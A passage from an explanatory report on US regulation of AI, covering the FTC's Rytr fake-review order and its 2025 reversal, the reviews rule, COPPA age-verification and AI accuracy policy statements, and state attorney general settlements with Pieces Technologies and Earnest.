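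Rytr settled on the terms described in the FTC's *Rytr LLC; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024). For 20 years the company could not sell or advertise any service dedicated to generating reviews or promoted for that purpose, and it had to keep records and report to the agency. The order required no payment and let Rytr go on selling its general writing tools. Rytr had already withdrawn its review feature by the time the FTC announced the case.

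### What the dissenters objected to

The three Democratic commissioners voted for the settlement and the two Republicans, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, voted against it. The majority had not identified any Rytr review that anyone had posted. Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, argued that unfairness requires proof of harm, and that the majority had assumed users posted Rytr's drafts online without correcting them.

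Consumer Reports answered that the statute also covers practices that are *likely* to cause injury, so the FTC did not have to wait for injury to occur. That is a fair reading, but it doesn't explain the gap in the evidence. The FTC had the text of individual reviews and could presumably have searched for some of them online, but it cited no results from any such search.

The two sides also disagreed about what the tool was for. Holyoak saw it as a drafting aid. The invented line about shedding might remind a customer that the dog was in fact shedding more, and the customer could say so in the review. Consumer Reports replied that Rytr had advertised "four easy steps", none of which was editing. An honest user would have to replace most of the invented details, which would defeat the purpose of the tool. Truth in Advertising (2024), another consumer group that backed the settlement, stressed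 that Rytr did not require users to enter anything about their own experience with a product.

The usage figures partly support both sides. Holyoak pointed out that Rytr offered up to three versions at a time, which suggested that the company expected users to compare and choose. But even if the subscriber with the replica handbags asked for three versions every time, generating 39,200 reviews in one month would have taken more than 420 requests a day, and nobody drafts honest reviews at that rate. However, only 630 subscribers had generated more than 100 reviews each. Rytr earned $3.8 million in the year to May 2023, which at $29 a month or less implies an average of about 11,000 paying subscribers or more, so the heavy users were a small minority. The FTC didn't report how many people had used the feature only a few times, as someone drafting an honest review would.

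Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, focused on the means-and-instrumentalities charge. Pencils, printers and word processors can help someone write a false review, and Section 5 does not ban them. Ferguson compared Rytr's tool to the Betamax video recorder, whose maker the Supreme Court refused to hold liable for copyright infringement in 1984 because the machine also had substantial lawful uses. In his view, the supplier of a product with lawful and unlawful uses breaks Section 5 only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use it to deceive. Ferguson also thought it too early to regulate AI aggressively, and worried about the free speech of people who use software to write.

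Consumer Reports applied the same test, "reason to know", and thought Rytr met it. The company's own records showed thousands of reviews for the same products. Consumer Reports also cited Qchex, which let customers create checks on any bank account number without adequate safeguards. The FTC had successfully sued Qchex under Section 5 for failing to prevent foreseeable fraud. The comparison is useful but imperfect, since a check drawn on a stranger's account does direct financial harm and the FTC had not shown that any Rytr review reached a shopper. The two sides mostly disagreed about whether the usage records were enough to put Rytr on notice, which a trial could have settled.

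The FTC had faced the same problem a few months earlier, while writing a rule against impersonating businesses or government agencies. Ferguson recalled that the draft also made it illegal to supply the means for impersonation. Commenters warned that this would catch suppliers who had no idea what their customers were doing. The FTC removed the provision and proposed a new version limited to suppliers who knew or had reason to know.

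In the Rytr case, the public could comment only after the company had agreed to the terms. TechNet, a technology trade group, objected for much the same reasons as the dissenters, according to MediaPost's *FTC Finalizes Settlement With AI Company Rytr*. The FTC replied to eight commenters and approved the order on December 16, 2024, by the same 3–2 vote.

More broadly, Holyoak argued that the FTC should not use settlements to advance legal theories that a court would probably reject, because other companies study the settlements and change their behavior. The law firm Kelley Drye warned in *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness* that the case made it uncertain when a service provider would be held responsible for its customers' misuse.

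The order would have done little on its own to reduce the supply of fake reviews. Consumer Reports asked ChatGPT for ten fake five-star reviews of a restaurant in Washington and got them. Consumer Reports thought a general chatbot should be treated differently from Rytr's feature, because blocking every possible misuse costs more and could block good uses too. That may well be right legally, but a seller who lost access to Rytr's feature could easily have turned to a chatbot.

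### Two commissioners set the order aside

By December 2025 the FTC had only two members, Ferguson (now chairman) and Mark Meador, both Republicans. President Trump had dismissed the remaining Democrats in March, and Holyoak had left in the autumn.

Trump had also changed the agency's instructions. His Executive Order 14179, signed on January 23, 2025, called for an AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July. The plan directs the FTC to review its final orders and, where appropriate, to seek to change or set aside any that "unduly burden AI innovation". According to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*, the FTC must also review investigations begun under President Biden to confirm that their legal theories do not impose such a burden. The Rytr reversal, on December 22, 2025, was the first FTC action to carry out the plan, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*.

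The FTC can reopen an order if the facts or the law have changed, or if the public interest requires it. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, Ferguson and Meador relied on the public interest. They concluded that the 2024 complaint did not describe a violation of Section 5. They reasoned that an order that corrects no violation cannot benefit anyone, so any burden it places on innovation is undue.

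On means and instrumentalities, they described three situations in which the doctrine applies and found that Rytr's case fitted none of them.

- A supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material. The FTC had not alleged that Rytr itself did this, only that its customers might have used its tool to do so.
- The product is inherently deceptive. Rytr's was not, because a customer could use it to draft an honest review.
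- The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to break Section 5. The FTC had reported high volumes, but it had not alleged that Rytr knew or should have known about any deceptive use, or that anyone had published the reviews.

On unfairness, the two commissioners found no adequate allegation of injury or likely injury. They also faulted the earlier majority for asserting without evidence that the tool had no legitimate use, when that majority had written that the tool produced detailed reviews quickly and with little effort. They added that new tools benefit consumers, even though almost all tools have illegal uses.

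Some of this reasoning is solid, since a judge would probably have wanted a clear allegation that Rytr knew what its heaviest users were doing, and the complaint lacked one. Other parts are weaker. Ferguson and Meador wrote that the complaint acknowledged an honest use for the tool, as a source of editable first drafts. In the paragraph they cited, the FTC had written only that Rytr generated "genuine-sounding, detailed reviews quickly and with little user effort", and elsewhere in the complaint it had denied that the feature had any real legitimate use. The commissioners did not discuss the best evidence of misuse in the case, a subscriber who generated thousands of reviews for a business that was apparently their own. They also rejected the likelihood of injury in a single sentence, without explaining why tens of thousands of invented reviews were unlikely to hurt anyone.

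No court has ruled on either version of the argument. Rytr consented to the order in 2024 and to its removal in 2025, waiving its right to formal notice and 30 days to respond. The order was supposed to last 20 years but lasted 53 weeks. The groups that had supported it had no practical way to appeal.

When the FTC announced the reversal, Christopher Mufarrige, who heads its consumer protection bureau, objected to condemning a technology because someone could misuse it. He said the agency was targeting "fraud and tangible consumer harm".

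### The AI Comply cases that lasted

The other four cases survived the change of administration. The results for the three online-store schemes come from *FTC Cracks Down on Deceptive AI Claims and Schemes*, a blog post that Werner (2024) wrote for an AI audit firm and updated in August 2025.

| Defendant | What the FTC alleged | First vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | It sold a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it matched a human one | 5–0 | Order still in force in December 2025, with a $193,000 payment |
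| Ascend Ecom | It promised income from AI-powered online stores and took at least $25 million | 5–0 | Permanent ban on marketing business opportunities |
| Ecommerce Empire Builders | It sold "AI-powered" stores, for as much as $35,000, that made little or no money | 5–0 | Permanent ban on marketing business opportunities |
| FBA Machine | It guaranteed income from stores using AI software, costing buyers over $15.9 million | 5–0 | Shut down, with its operators barred from similar schemes |
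| Rytr | It supplied a tool for writing fake reviews | 3–2 | Order set aside after a year |

In all four surviving cases, the FTC accused the company of lying to its own customers about what it was selling. The customers had paid money and could say what they had lost or failed to get. AI made the sales pitch more attractive, but the legal question would have been the same if DoNotPay had promised a human lawyer's services and failed to provide them. In *FTC Unveils Expanded Crackdown on AI Abuses* (2024), the law firm Arnold & Porter grouped these four cases together and treated the Rytr theory as the novel one.

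Ferguson supported the DoNotPay case on the same day he dissented in Rytr. The FTC made the DoNotPay order final on January 17, 2025, three days before Trump took office, and Ferguson and Meador later cited it as the kind of case they would keep bringing. The order required DoNotPay to warn people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the limits of its legal features, and it bars the company from claiming to replace a professional without evidence. The SEC has brought similar fraud cases over false claims about AI.

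### How the FTC made its rule on reviews

For most consumer-protection rules, the FTC must follow a slower procedure under the Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act of 1975 and later amendments, which added several steps to notice and comment. The agency must publish an advance notice before it proposes a rule, show that the practice is prevalent, and hold an informal hearing if anyone asks for one. Parties can cross-examine witnesses about disputed facts that matter to the outcome.

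These steps took 21 months for the reviews rule, from the advance notice in November 2022 to publication in August 2024. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) records 42 relevant comments on the advance notice and 100 on the July 2023 proposal, most of them supportive. Three parties asked to speak at a hearing. One, a trade association called the Interactive Advertising Bureau, argued that the FTC had underestimated the cost of compliance.

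The presiding officer held an extra session on that question in March 2024. The association's only witness, its head of public policy, reported two surveys of its members. The association represents more than 700 companies, but only 18 answered one survey and 19 the other. The officer decided that the evidence could not show whether the costs would be minimal, and the FTC went ahead. All five commissioners, including Ferguson and Holyoak, voted for the final rule.

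The rule took effect on October 21, 2024. It bans businesses from creating or selling reviews by people who do not exist, who never used the product or who misrepresent their experience of it. The ban covers such reviews when AI writes them. A business that buys them is liable if it knew or should have known they were fake, for example because a batch arrived suspiciously fast or described the wrong product. The rule also bans paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative, hiding that a reviewer is an insider, passing off a company-run review site as independent, some ways of suppressing bad reviews, and trading in fake followers.

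The rule gives the FTC much greater power to punish than the Rytr order does. In 2024 a court could impose a civil penalty of up to $51,744 for each violation if the business knew or plainly should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive and that the rule prohibited it. If a judge counted every review separately, a company that bought 100 fake reviews could in theory owe about $5.2 million. Judges decide how to count the violations and can set much lower amounts.

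The procedure also narrowed the rule. The FTC had planned to ban "review hijacking", in which a seller attaches reviews of one product to a different one. Commenters disagreed about what counts as a different product, and one raised this as a disputed question of fact. The FTC could not resolve these concerns with the evidence it had gathered, so it dropped the provision. It also exempted websites that merely host other people's reviews from the main bans. Consumer Reports had wanted platforms to take reasonable steps against fakes, but the FTC said that was beyond the scope of the rulemaking. Shoppers therefore still depend on platforms to remove most fake reviews.

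The rule would not have settled the Rytr dispute. It took effect after Rytr withdrew its review feature, and the FTC declined to say whether its statute allows it to pursue companies that only assist a violation. To enforce the rule's ban on creating or selling fake reviews, the FTC would probably have needed to show that someone had posted them, because the rule applies to consumer reviews that appear on a site for displaying them. The rule clearly covers people who used Rytr's output to promote their own businesses, though.

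### Ten warning letters

Opponents had 60 days from the date of the rule to ask a federal appeals court to review it, and none appears to have done so. Because the deadline runs from that date, the extra time that *Corner Post* gives new businesses to sue does not help later opponents of this rule.

On December 22, 2025, fourteen months after its rule on reviews took effect, the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies that it did not name. Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule* describes the letters as the agency's first public enforcement action under the rule. In the published version, the FTC wrote that it had "reason to believe" each company was breaking or had broken the rule. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Sends Warning Letters to Companies*, the FTC's examples included paying employees for five-star reviews from friends and family,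 and getting reviews from people who had never used the product.

The letters were not formal findings and imposed no penalties. They may make a penalty easier to win later, because a company that has received one can hardly claim it did not know about the rule. But the ten letters are a weak deterrent for other businesses, which cannot see who received them or what happened next.

DLA Piper's *FTC issues consumer review warning letters and vacates AI consent order* (2025) notes that the FTC announced the letters and the Rytr reversal on the same day. The agency warned businesses that obtain fake reviews while lifting its order against a company whose software could write them. The two decisions are consistent if one accepts Ferguson's view that the law should punish the person who deceives, and the toolmaker only if it knew. They would be harder to defend if tools made fake reviews so cheap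 to produce that the FTC could catch only a few of the people posting them.

### Why the FTC mostly brings cases

Until 2021 the FTC had a fairly quick way to recover money for consumers. Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets it ask a federal court for an injunction, and courts had long used it to order refunds too. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that section 13(b) does not authorize such payments, overturning an order for $1.27 billion against a payday lending business.

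Where no rule or special statute applies, the FTC now has to go through two proceedings to get refunds. It must first prove a violation before its own tribunal, issue a cease-and-desist order and wait for any appeal to end. It must then sue in federal court and show that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. When a company breaks a rule, the agency can go straight to court for refunds or civil penalties, which it named as one of the main benefits of the reviews rule when it published it.

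*AMG* therefore gave the FTC a strong reason to write rules, but its attempts to do so show why it still relies on cases. In October 2024, five years after its advance notice, it voted 3–2 to adopt a rule requiring companies to make cancelling a subscription as easy as signing up for one. Industry groups sued, and in July 2025 a federal appeals court vacated the whole rule, days before companies had to comply with its main provisions. The FTC had estimated that the rule would cost the economy less than $100 million a year, which excused it from publishing a preliminary analysis of costs and alternatives. The presiding officer at the hearing found that the cost would be higher than that. The FTC then published only a final analysis, and the court held that this had denied opponents the chance to comment on a preliminary one.

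The rules on reviews and subscriptions went through the same special procedure, and in both cases an industry group used the hearing to contest the cost estimate. The group's evidence was too weak to affect the outcome for the reviews rule. The same kind of objection eventually defeated the subscription rule, leaving the FTC with no enforceable rule after five years of work.

The agency could still bring cancellation cases under a 2010 statute on online subscriptions, which allows civil penalties. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle such a case over Prime memberships. Cases can therefore recover much more money when Congress has written a specific law to support them than when the agency relies on Section 5 alone, as it did against Rytr.

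Under Khan, the FTC began work on a rule about "commercial surveillance". In August 2022 it published an advance notice with 95 questions about how companies collect and use personal data, including questions about errors and discrimination in automated decisions. The rule could have become the agency's broadest on AI, but the questions covered a large part of the digital economy, and the FTC would have had to prove that each practice it banned was prevalent and answer every dispute over costs. It had not proposed a text when its majority changed in January 2025. In 2026 the agency chose a faster and less binding tool, issuing policy statements on age checks and AI accuracy.

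## FTC policy statements on age checks and on AI accuracy

The earlier of the two statements concerns the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA), which requires commercial websites and apps to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. Congress told the FTC to set the detailed requirements by rule. A company that breaks the COPPA Rule risks a civil penalty, which in 2025 could reach $53,088 per violation.

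According to *Explaining COPPA* (Rijo, 2026), the rule covers services directed to children, and it covers general-audience services only when they actually know that a user is under 13. In 2025 the FTC formally defined a "mixed audience" group in between, for services that appeal to children but have a different main audience. These services may find out a user's age first and seek consent only for those under 13, but they can collect almost nothing until they know the age.

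### When checking a child's age breaks the rule

Sites have often asked users their age, but a child can lie. Newer tools examine a face, an identity document or the user's behavior. The COPPA rule has treated photographs as personal information since 2013, and its latest amendments added biometric data. Those amendments took full effect on April 22, 2026, according to EMARKETER's *As COPPA tightens children's data rules, marketers turn to context* (2026). If a face scan shows that a user is 11, the site has already collected a child's data without asking a parent.

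The conflict is clearest for mixed-audience sites, which have to limit what they collect until they know the user's age. A general-audience site doesn't know when it scans a child's face that the user is a child, so it arguably hasn't yet broken any rule. Panelists at an FTC workshop in January 2026 asked whether age checks without consent create liability, but the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in its summary of the discussion, lists the question as still open.

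A general-audience site also has a reason not to check its users' ages. COPPA imposes almost no duties on the site while it doesn't know their ages, but all the duties apply once a check identifies an 11-year-old. Julie Dawson of Yoti, a company that sells age checks, calls this the "actual knowledge" paradox in IAPP's *FTC policy statement signals COPPA enforcement flexibility around age verification practices* (2026).

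### What the FTC promised

On February 25, 2026, Ferguson and Meador voted 2–0 to issue the FTC's *COPPA – Enforcement Policy Statement Promoting the Adoption of Age-Verification Technology*. The agency promised not to bring a COPPA case against a general-audience or mixed-audience service that collects personal information to determine a user's age without first getting a parent's consent. Sites aimed mainly at children get no relief, because they must treat every user as a child anyway. To qualify, a company must meet six conditions:

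- It uses the information only to determine age.
- It deletes the information promptly once it has done so.
- It shares the information only with third parties that it has reasonable grounds to trust, and that promise in writing to protect it, not to reuse it and to delete it.
- It tells parents and children in its privacy policy what it collects.
- It keeps the information reasonably secure.
- It takes reasonable steps to determine that the tool is likely to be reasonably accurate.

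The company must also follow the rest of the COPPA Rule. Meador said in March that the FTC was "willing and eager" to enforce the new amendments, as Davis Polk (2026) reports.

These conditions are sensible and would fit in a rule, but compliance is hard to check. Although a company that ignores them loses the FTC's leniency, it doesn't have to register with the agency or report to it, and outsiders can't see whether it deleted a face scan. The FTC has no examiners to inspect companies. The notice in the privacy policy does little for parents who don't know that their child visited the site.

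### How accurate an AI age check has to be

The promise extends to AI because the FTC defined "age verification" to include tools that estimate a user's age and tools that infer it from various signals. An estimation tool typically runs a selfie through a machine-learning model trained on faces of known ages. Inference can work without a picture. Rijo reports that Google began using machine learning to estimate ages in the United States in July 2025 and that it turns off personalized advertising for accounts the model classifies as belonging to minors.

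Such models miss some children and wrongly flag some older people, and the FTC set no limit on these errors. A hypothetical site might have a million visitors, 20,000 of them under 13, and a tool that catches 90% of the children and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. The tool would find 18,000 children and miss 2,000. It would also flag 49,000 older people, who may then have to prove their age some other way. The site would have collected data on a million people, and only about a quarter of those it flagged would be children.

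The FTC did not say whether that counts as "reasonably accurate." It had a legal reason to avoid giving a number, since the court in the 1987 case on food contaminants treated published thresholds as a rule that needed notice and comment. The vaguer wording is safer for the agency, but it gives a company little idea of whether its tool qualifies.

### The rule that is supposed to follow

The promise lasts until the FTC withdraws it or publishes final rule amendments on age checks. The agency said in February that it would begin reviewing the rule "in the coming months". The review will require notice and comment, as the law firm network GALA notes. The FTC does not appear to have opened it as of late November 2026.

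COPPA amendments go through ordinary notice and comment, without the extra steps the FTC had to follow for its rule on reviews, but they can still take years. The last round began in July 2019, drew more than 175,000 comments and ended with a published text in April 2025. Ferguson voted for those amendments but thought the agency had "missed the opportunity" to deal with age checks, according to the law firm Wiley's *FTC Announces COPPA Policy Enforcement Statement, Forthcoming Rule Review* (2026). As chairman, he dealt with age checks by policy statement about a month after the workshop.

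The FTC has previously turned a promise not to enforce a rule into a formal exception. In 2017 it said it would not enforce COPPA against services that briefly recorded a child's voice to carry out a spoken request and then deleted the recording. It added a similar exception to the COPPA Rule in the 2025 amendments. For the more than seven years in between, companies that made voice assistants had only the policy statement to rely on.

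### What the promise cannot do

The promise covers only cases the FTC might bring. COPPA also lets state attorneys general sue in federal court over violations of the same rule, and the FTC cannot waive their claims. State officials may well follow the FTC's lead, but they don't have to.

Families cannot sue under COPPA, but they can sometimes sue under state law over the same conduct. In *Jones v. Google* (2022), a case about data YouTube collected from children, a federal appeals court held that COPPA did not preempt (override) the families' state-law claims. Illinois separately lets people sue companies that scan their faces without written consent.

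A later commission could withdraw the statement in a day and sue over what companies did while it was in force. If it wanted civil penalties, it would generally have to sue within five years. The FTC warned that the statement creates no "substantive rights or entitlements". The agency promised not to sue but did not call the conduct legal, and courts generally don't accept such a promise as a defense. A judge could still reduce the penalty for a company that had met all the statement's conditions.

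### The objection that the FTC rewrote the law

Ben Sperry of the International Center for Law & Economics makes the main case against the statement in *COPPA, Age Verification, and the FTC's Enforcement End Run* (2026). He reads the act as having no exception for collecting data to learn whether someone is a child, so he argues that the FTC is inviting companies to do what Congress prohibited. He also argues that because reliable checks have to screen everyone, a law meant to limit data collection would end up expanding it, and that databases of faces and identity documents would attract hackers.

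Sperry also suspects that the FTC's leniency on age checks is a way around the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Federal courts have blocked a series of state laws that required age checks on social media. By encouraging the checks instead of requiring them, the FTC could get much the same result without a mandate that a court could strike down. Sperry concedes that enforcement discretion is lawful.

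The law firm Pillsbury defends the statement as a pragmatic response to a problem. A company could face a state law that requires an age check and a federal rule that seems to forbid one. The FTC also argues, reasonably, that the tools protect children, since a child under 13 who lies about their age gets none of COPPA's protections. The free-speech worry seems weaker to the extent that companies remain free not to check.

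This is a good argument for changing the rule but a weaker one for promising not to enforce it. The FTC exempted a whole category of conduct in advance and said it did so to encourage that conduct. Under Price's distinction between setting priorities and licensing violations, that is licensing. The statement's best defense is that the exemption is narrow and temporary, but the claim that it is temporary gets weaker the longer the FTC goes without proposing a rule.

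A rule would also be open to a legal challenge that the promise avoids. Congress listed exceptions to parental consent in the act, and the FTC has added others. Since *Loper Bright*, a judge hearing that challenge would decide independently whether the act allows another.

### Executive Order 14365

The statement on AI accuracy began as an instruction from the president. A bill before the Senate in 2025 included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, but senators voted 99–1 in July to remove it. An attempt to add a moratorium to a defense bill also failed. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", which directed federal agencies to pursue the same goal.

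In *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, Moriarty (2026), a privacy lawyer who advised Lina Khan at the FTC, describes what the order required. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would preempt state ones, and officials to draft a legislative proposal for Congress. It gave the FTC 90 days to explain when the agency's ban on deception preempts state laws that make companies alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models. It cited Colorado's AI law, which required companies to guard against algorithmic discrimination, as an example.

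The 90-day deadline passed in March 2026 without a statement from the FTC, although some accounts wrongly report that it issued one that month. After Colorado replaced its law in May, some observers assumed the FTC had dropped the project. But on July 1 the FTC released a proposal, again by a 2–0 vote, and invited comments until the end of the month.

The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) was still a proposal at the end of August, according to the Federal Register, and no final version seems to have followed.

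### How accurate output becomes a promise

Under Section 5, a company deceives consumers if its statements, omissions or practices are likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that affects their choices. The FTC has to apply that test to the training of AI models. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains most fully how it does so.

In its policy statement on AI accuracy, the FTC argues that AI companies have told the public in their marketing, "explicitly and implicitly," that their systems try to achieve what users ask for, as accurately as technology and resources allow. Users therefore reasonably expect truthful answers. A company that secretly trains its system to pursue some other goal defeats that expectation and may have deceived them, and wanting to comply with a state law is no defense. According to Inside Privacy (2026), the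 FTC's examples include changing outputs to advance ideological goals, to respond to political or public pressure, or to avoid liability under certain state laws.

Ordinary errors ("hallucinations") do not count as deception, though a company could still deceive people about how often they occur. Disclosure can also prevent liability, but it must be prominent and lasting enough to change what users expect, so a line in the terms of service would probably not be enough.

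Much of the FTC's language concerns ideology in chatbots' answers, but Moriarty points out that its legal argument concerns what companies claim about their chatbots. A company may build a politically slanted chatbot if it doesn't claim the chatbot is neutral. The FTC's aggressive step is to treat nearly every AI company as having implicitly promised neutrality unless the company clearly says it hasn't. In an earlier case, *International Harvester*, the commission itself refused to treat pure silence as deception because it feared that deception would then have almost no limits.

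The word "accurate" causes a different problem. A developer might find that its system for ranking job applicants, which learned from past hiring decisions, marks women down, and correct it partly to avoid liability in Colorado. On the FTC's theory, an employer who expected the best ranking may have been deceived if the developer didn't disclose the correction. The National Consumer Law Center rejects the assumption that removing bias makes a system less accurate in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*.

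The corrected ranking is worse at predicting whom past managers hired but may be better at predicting who will do the job well, so its accuracy depends on what it is supposed to predict. *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), by ZwillGen, another law firm, accuses the FTC of misunderstanding how companies build AI systems and what accuracy means.

### Why the preemption claim is weak

The FTC Act does not expressly override state law, so the FTC relies on implied preemption. Courts recognize two main forms. Federal law can occupy a whole field, leaving states no room to regulate, or it can conflict with a particular state law. A conflict exists if a company cannot obey both laws or if the state law obstructs Congress's goals.

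The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) considers the forms of preemption and finds that none applies. States have regulated deceptive business practices alongside the FTC for decades, so Section 5 does not occupy the field. ICLE knows of no state AI law that a company could obey only by violating Section 5. It also does not see how a state law would obstruct a statute as broad as Section 5, which has long coexisted with state consumer protection law.

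Under the FTC's own theory, a conflict is hard to find. If disclosure prevents deception, a company can change its model to satisfy Colorado's law, tell its users, and comply with both state and federal law. Only a state law that required secrecy would force a company to choose between the two, and the FTC identified none. The FTC wrote only that state law is preempted "to the extent it conflicts" with a federal scheme, which is true of any state law and doesn't show that Colorado's conflicts. Moriarty notes that Ferguson, as Virginia's solicitor general, had called the obstruction form of preemption "an incoherent doctrine".

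The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research and advocacy group, argues in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) that an agency cannot preempt state law with a policy statement, especially after Congress has declined to do so. A binding rule could have done more, since a valid federal regulation can override conflicting state law. To issue one, however, the FTC would have had to show that hidden steering was prevalent. The law firm BCLP found in *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive* (2026) that all but one of the FTC's examples were hypothetical. The exception was an ordinary false-advertising case, in which a company exaggerated how well its AI could replace customer service staff.

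### Two critics with different politics

EPIC and ICLE both asked the FTC to rethink its proposal, though they would disagree about most AI regulation. EPIC wants states to keep passing AI laws, while ICLE thinks a patchwork of state laws harms innovation and welcomes the FTC's call for a national framework.

EPIC argues that consumers expect companies to obey the law, including laws against discrimination, so a company that adjusts its system to comply is doing what they expect. It cites a poll in which 75% of respondents wanted companies to prove that AI used for jobs, loans and housing does not discriminate. Support for a policy isn't quite the same as what people believe about a product, but the general point holds. EPIC also argues that biased systems are likely to be unfair under Section 5, citing the FTC's 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over facial recognition that wrongly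 flagged customers.

ICLE's main concern is free speech. It argues that training a model involves editorial judgment, much like arranging a social media feed, and that the government may not correct the balance of views in either. False advertising gets less protection, so the FTC can pursue concrete false claims about a product. ICLE looked for such claims and mostly found warnings, such as OpenAI's statement that accuracy "will never reach 100%".

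Those warnings are weaker evidence than ICLE suggests. They disclose that the system makes mistakes, and the FTC has already excluded honest mistakes, but they don't disclose that a company has steered its answers towards a goal. ICLE has a stronger argument when it says that no major provider promised complete neutrality, which leaves the FTC depending on implied claims. *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026) raises the broader fear, which ICLE shares, that the government would become the arbiter of truth.

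### Who could take each statement to court

The FTC issued its COPPA promise on age checks without asking for comments, and the promise took effect at once. The FTC did ask for comments on its draft policy statement on AI accuracy, which has no legal force yet. BCLP says the agency had not done this before with a draft policy statement.

Because of *Heckler*, a parent who objects to the COPPA promise has little chance in court. A federal appeals court suggested in *Crowley Caribbean Transport v. Peña* (1994) that judges may review a general policy of non-enforcement, but the parent would still have to show a personal injury. The sites that rely on the promise have no reason to sue. The most likely court challenges are therefore lawsuits by states and private plaintiffs against the companies rather than the FTC.

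The companies threatened by the AI proposal have money and lawyers, and they would have a clear injury if the FTC acted on it. They would struggle to challenge a draft. If the FTC adopted the proposal, they could argue that it chills their speech, and courts are more willing to hear that kind of claim before any enforcement. Colorado might also sue if the FTC claimed to have overridden its law.

Until then, the threat affects companies mainly through their lawyers' advice. BCLP tells clients with consumer-facing AI tools to consider whether they need new disclaimers. For a company caught between Colorado and the FTC, the cheapest course is probably to follow the state law and disclose that it does so. The proposal may therefore lead to more disclaimers and only slightly less compliance with state law.

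A later commission could also use its theory to bring cases over other things users expect from AI. In December 2025 Ferguson and Meador set aside the Rytr order partly because the FTC had assumed too much about how people used the product. About six months later they proposed to find a promise of neutrality in the marketing of AI generally. Moriarty notes that users might just as reasonably expect a chatbot to recommend products in their interest rather than an advertiser's, or to use their personal data only for the purpose they shared it for.

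## State attorneys general: suits and settlements under general consumer law

An FTC promise not to sue does not bind the states. Each state's attorney general, its chief law officer, can enforce the state's own ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Many of these laws date from the 1960s and 1970s and use wording from Section 5. Since 2024, attorneys general have used them against a maker of hospital software, a student lender and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

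### What a state has to prove

One example of a general consumer law is Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, whose terms the state sets out in its complaint against OpenAI. Its test for deception is much like the FTC's. A practice is unfair if it offends established public policy and is immoral, oppressive or substantially injurious to consumers. The act covers anyone who advertises or supplies a good or service in Florida, so the state can sue an AI company without a rule about AI.

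Florida's law is in some ways stronger than Section 5. A court can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each willful violation, including the first, and "willful" covers conduct that the company should have known was unfair or deceptive. Florida's test for unfairness can also be looser. Congress tied the FTC's test to consumer injury in 1994, but many states kept an older test that gives more weight to public policy. A state using the older test could in principle bring a case like the one the FTC dropped against Rytr. Florida courts have applied both tests, and the state argues that OpenAI's conduct is unfair under either.

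### An error rate of one in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells generative AI that summarizes patients' records and drafts clinical notes. It advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000, which is the same threshold. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the Texas attorney general's office investigated, found the figures "likely inaccurate" and said they may have deceived hospitals about the product's safety. At least four Texas hospitals had received the software, according to *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*, a summary by the law firm Manatt.

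Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces in September 2024. The company paid nothing, denied wrongdoing and stood by its error rate. It accepted limits on its future marketing, including a duty to disclose its accuracy metrics clearly and conspicuously, according to Mondaq's *Novel settlement reached in generative AI deceptive trade practices healthcare investigation*.

That duty is useful because a hospital can't easily check such a number. If the rate counts severe errors per summary, staff would have to review about 300,000 summaries without finding one to be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 100,000. Finding none in 1,000 summaries would show only that the rate is probably below one in 330. Hospitals therefore depend on the company's measurement and need to know how the company made it.

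Texas's legal theory was that a specific figure Pieces had published was probably wrong. The FTC's surviving AI Comply cases were of the same kind.

### A lender's model and its applicants' colleges

In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general settled for $2.5 million with Earnest Operations, a student lender that used algorithmic models to decide who got a loan and at what price. Earnest had used a three-stage automated process since 2014, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025).

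One input to the process was the "Cohort Default Rate", the average rate at which borrowers from a college fail to repay. Two applicants with the same income and credit history could get different results because one attended a college whose other students defaulted more often. The state alleged that this variable penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. This is a claim of disparate impact, a form of discrimination in which a practice has unequal effects without sufficient justification, and it does not require proof of intent. President Trump had told federal agencies in April 2025 to give such claims low priority.

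The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) describes the other allegations against Earnest. The company allegedly failed to test its models for disparate impact and trained them on arbitrary human decisions. It also allegedly rejected some applicants automatically because of their immigration status, and sent inaccurate notices that kept applicants from understanding why it turned them down.

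Earnest agreed to pay the state $2.5 million and to stop using the college variable and the immigration rule. It must also set up a governance structure for its AI, write policies for using it lawfully, and report regularly to the attorney general. The announcement mentioned no compensation for rejected applicants.

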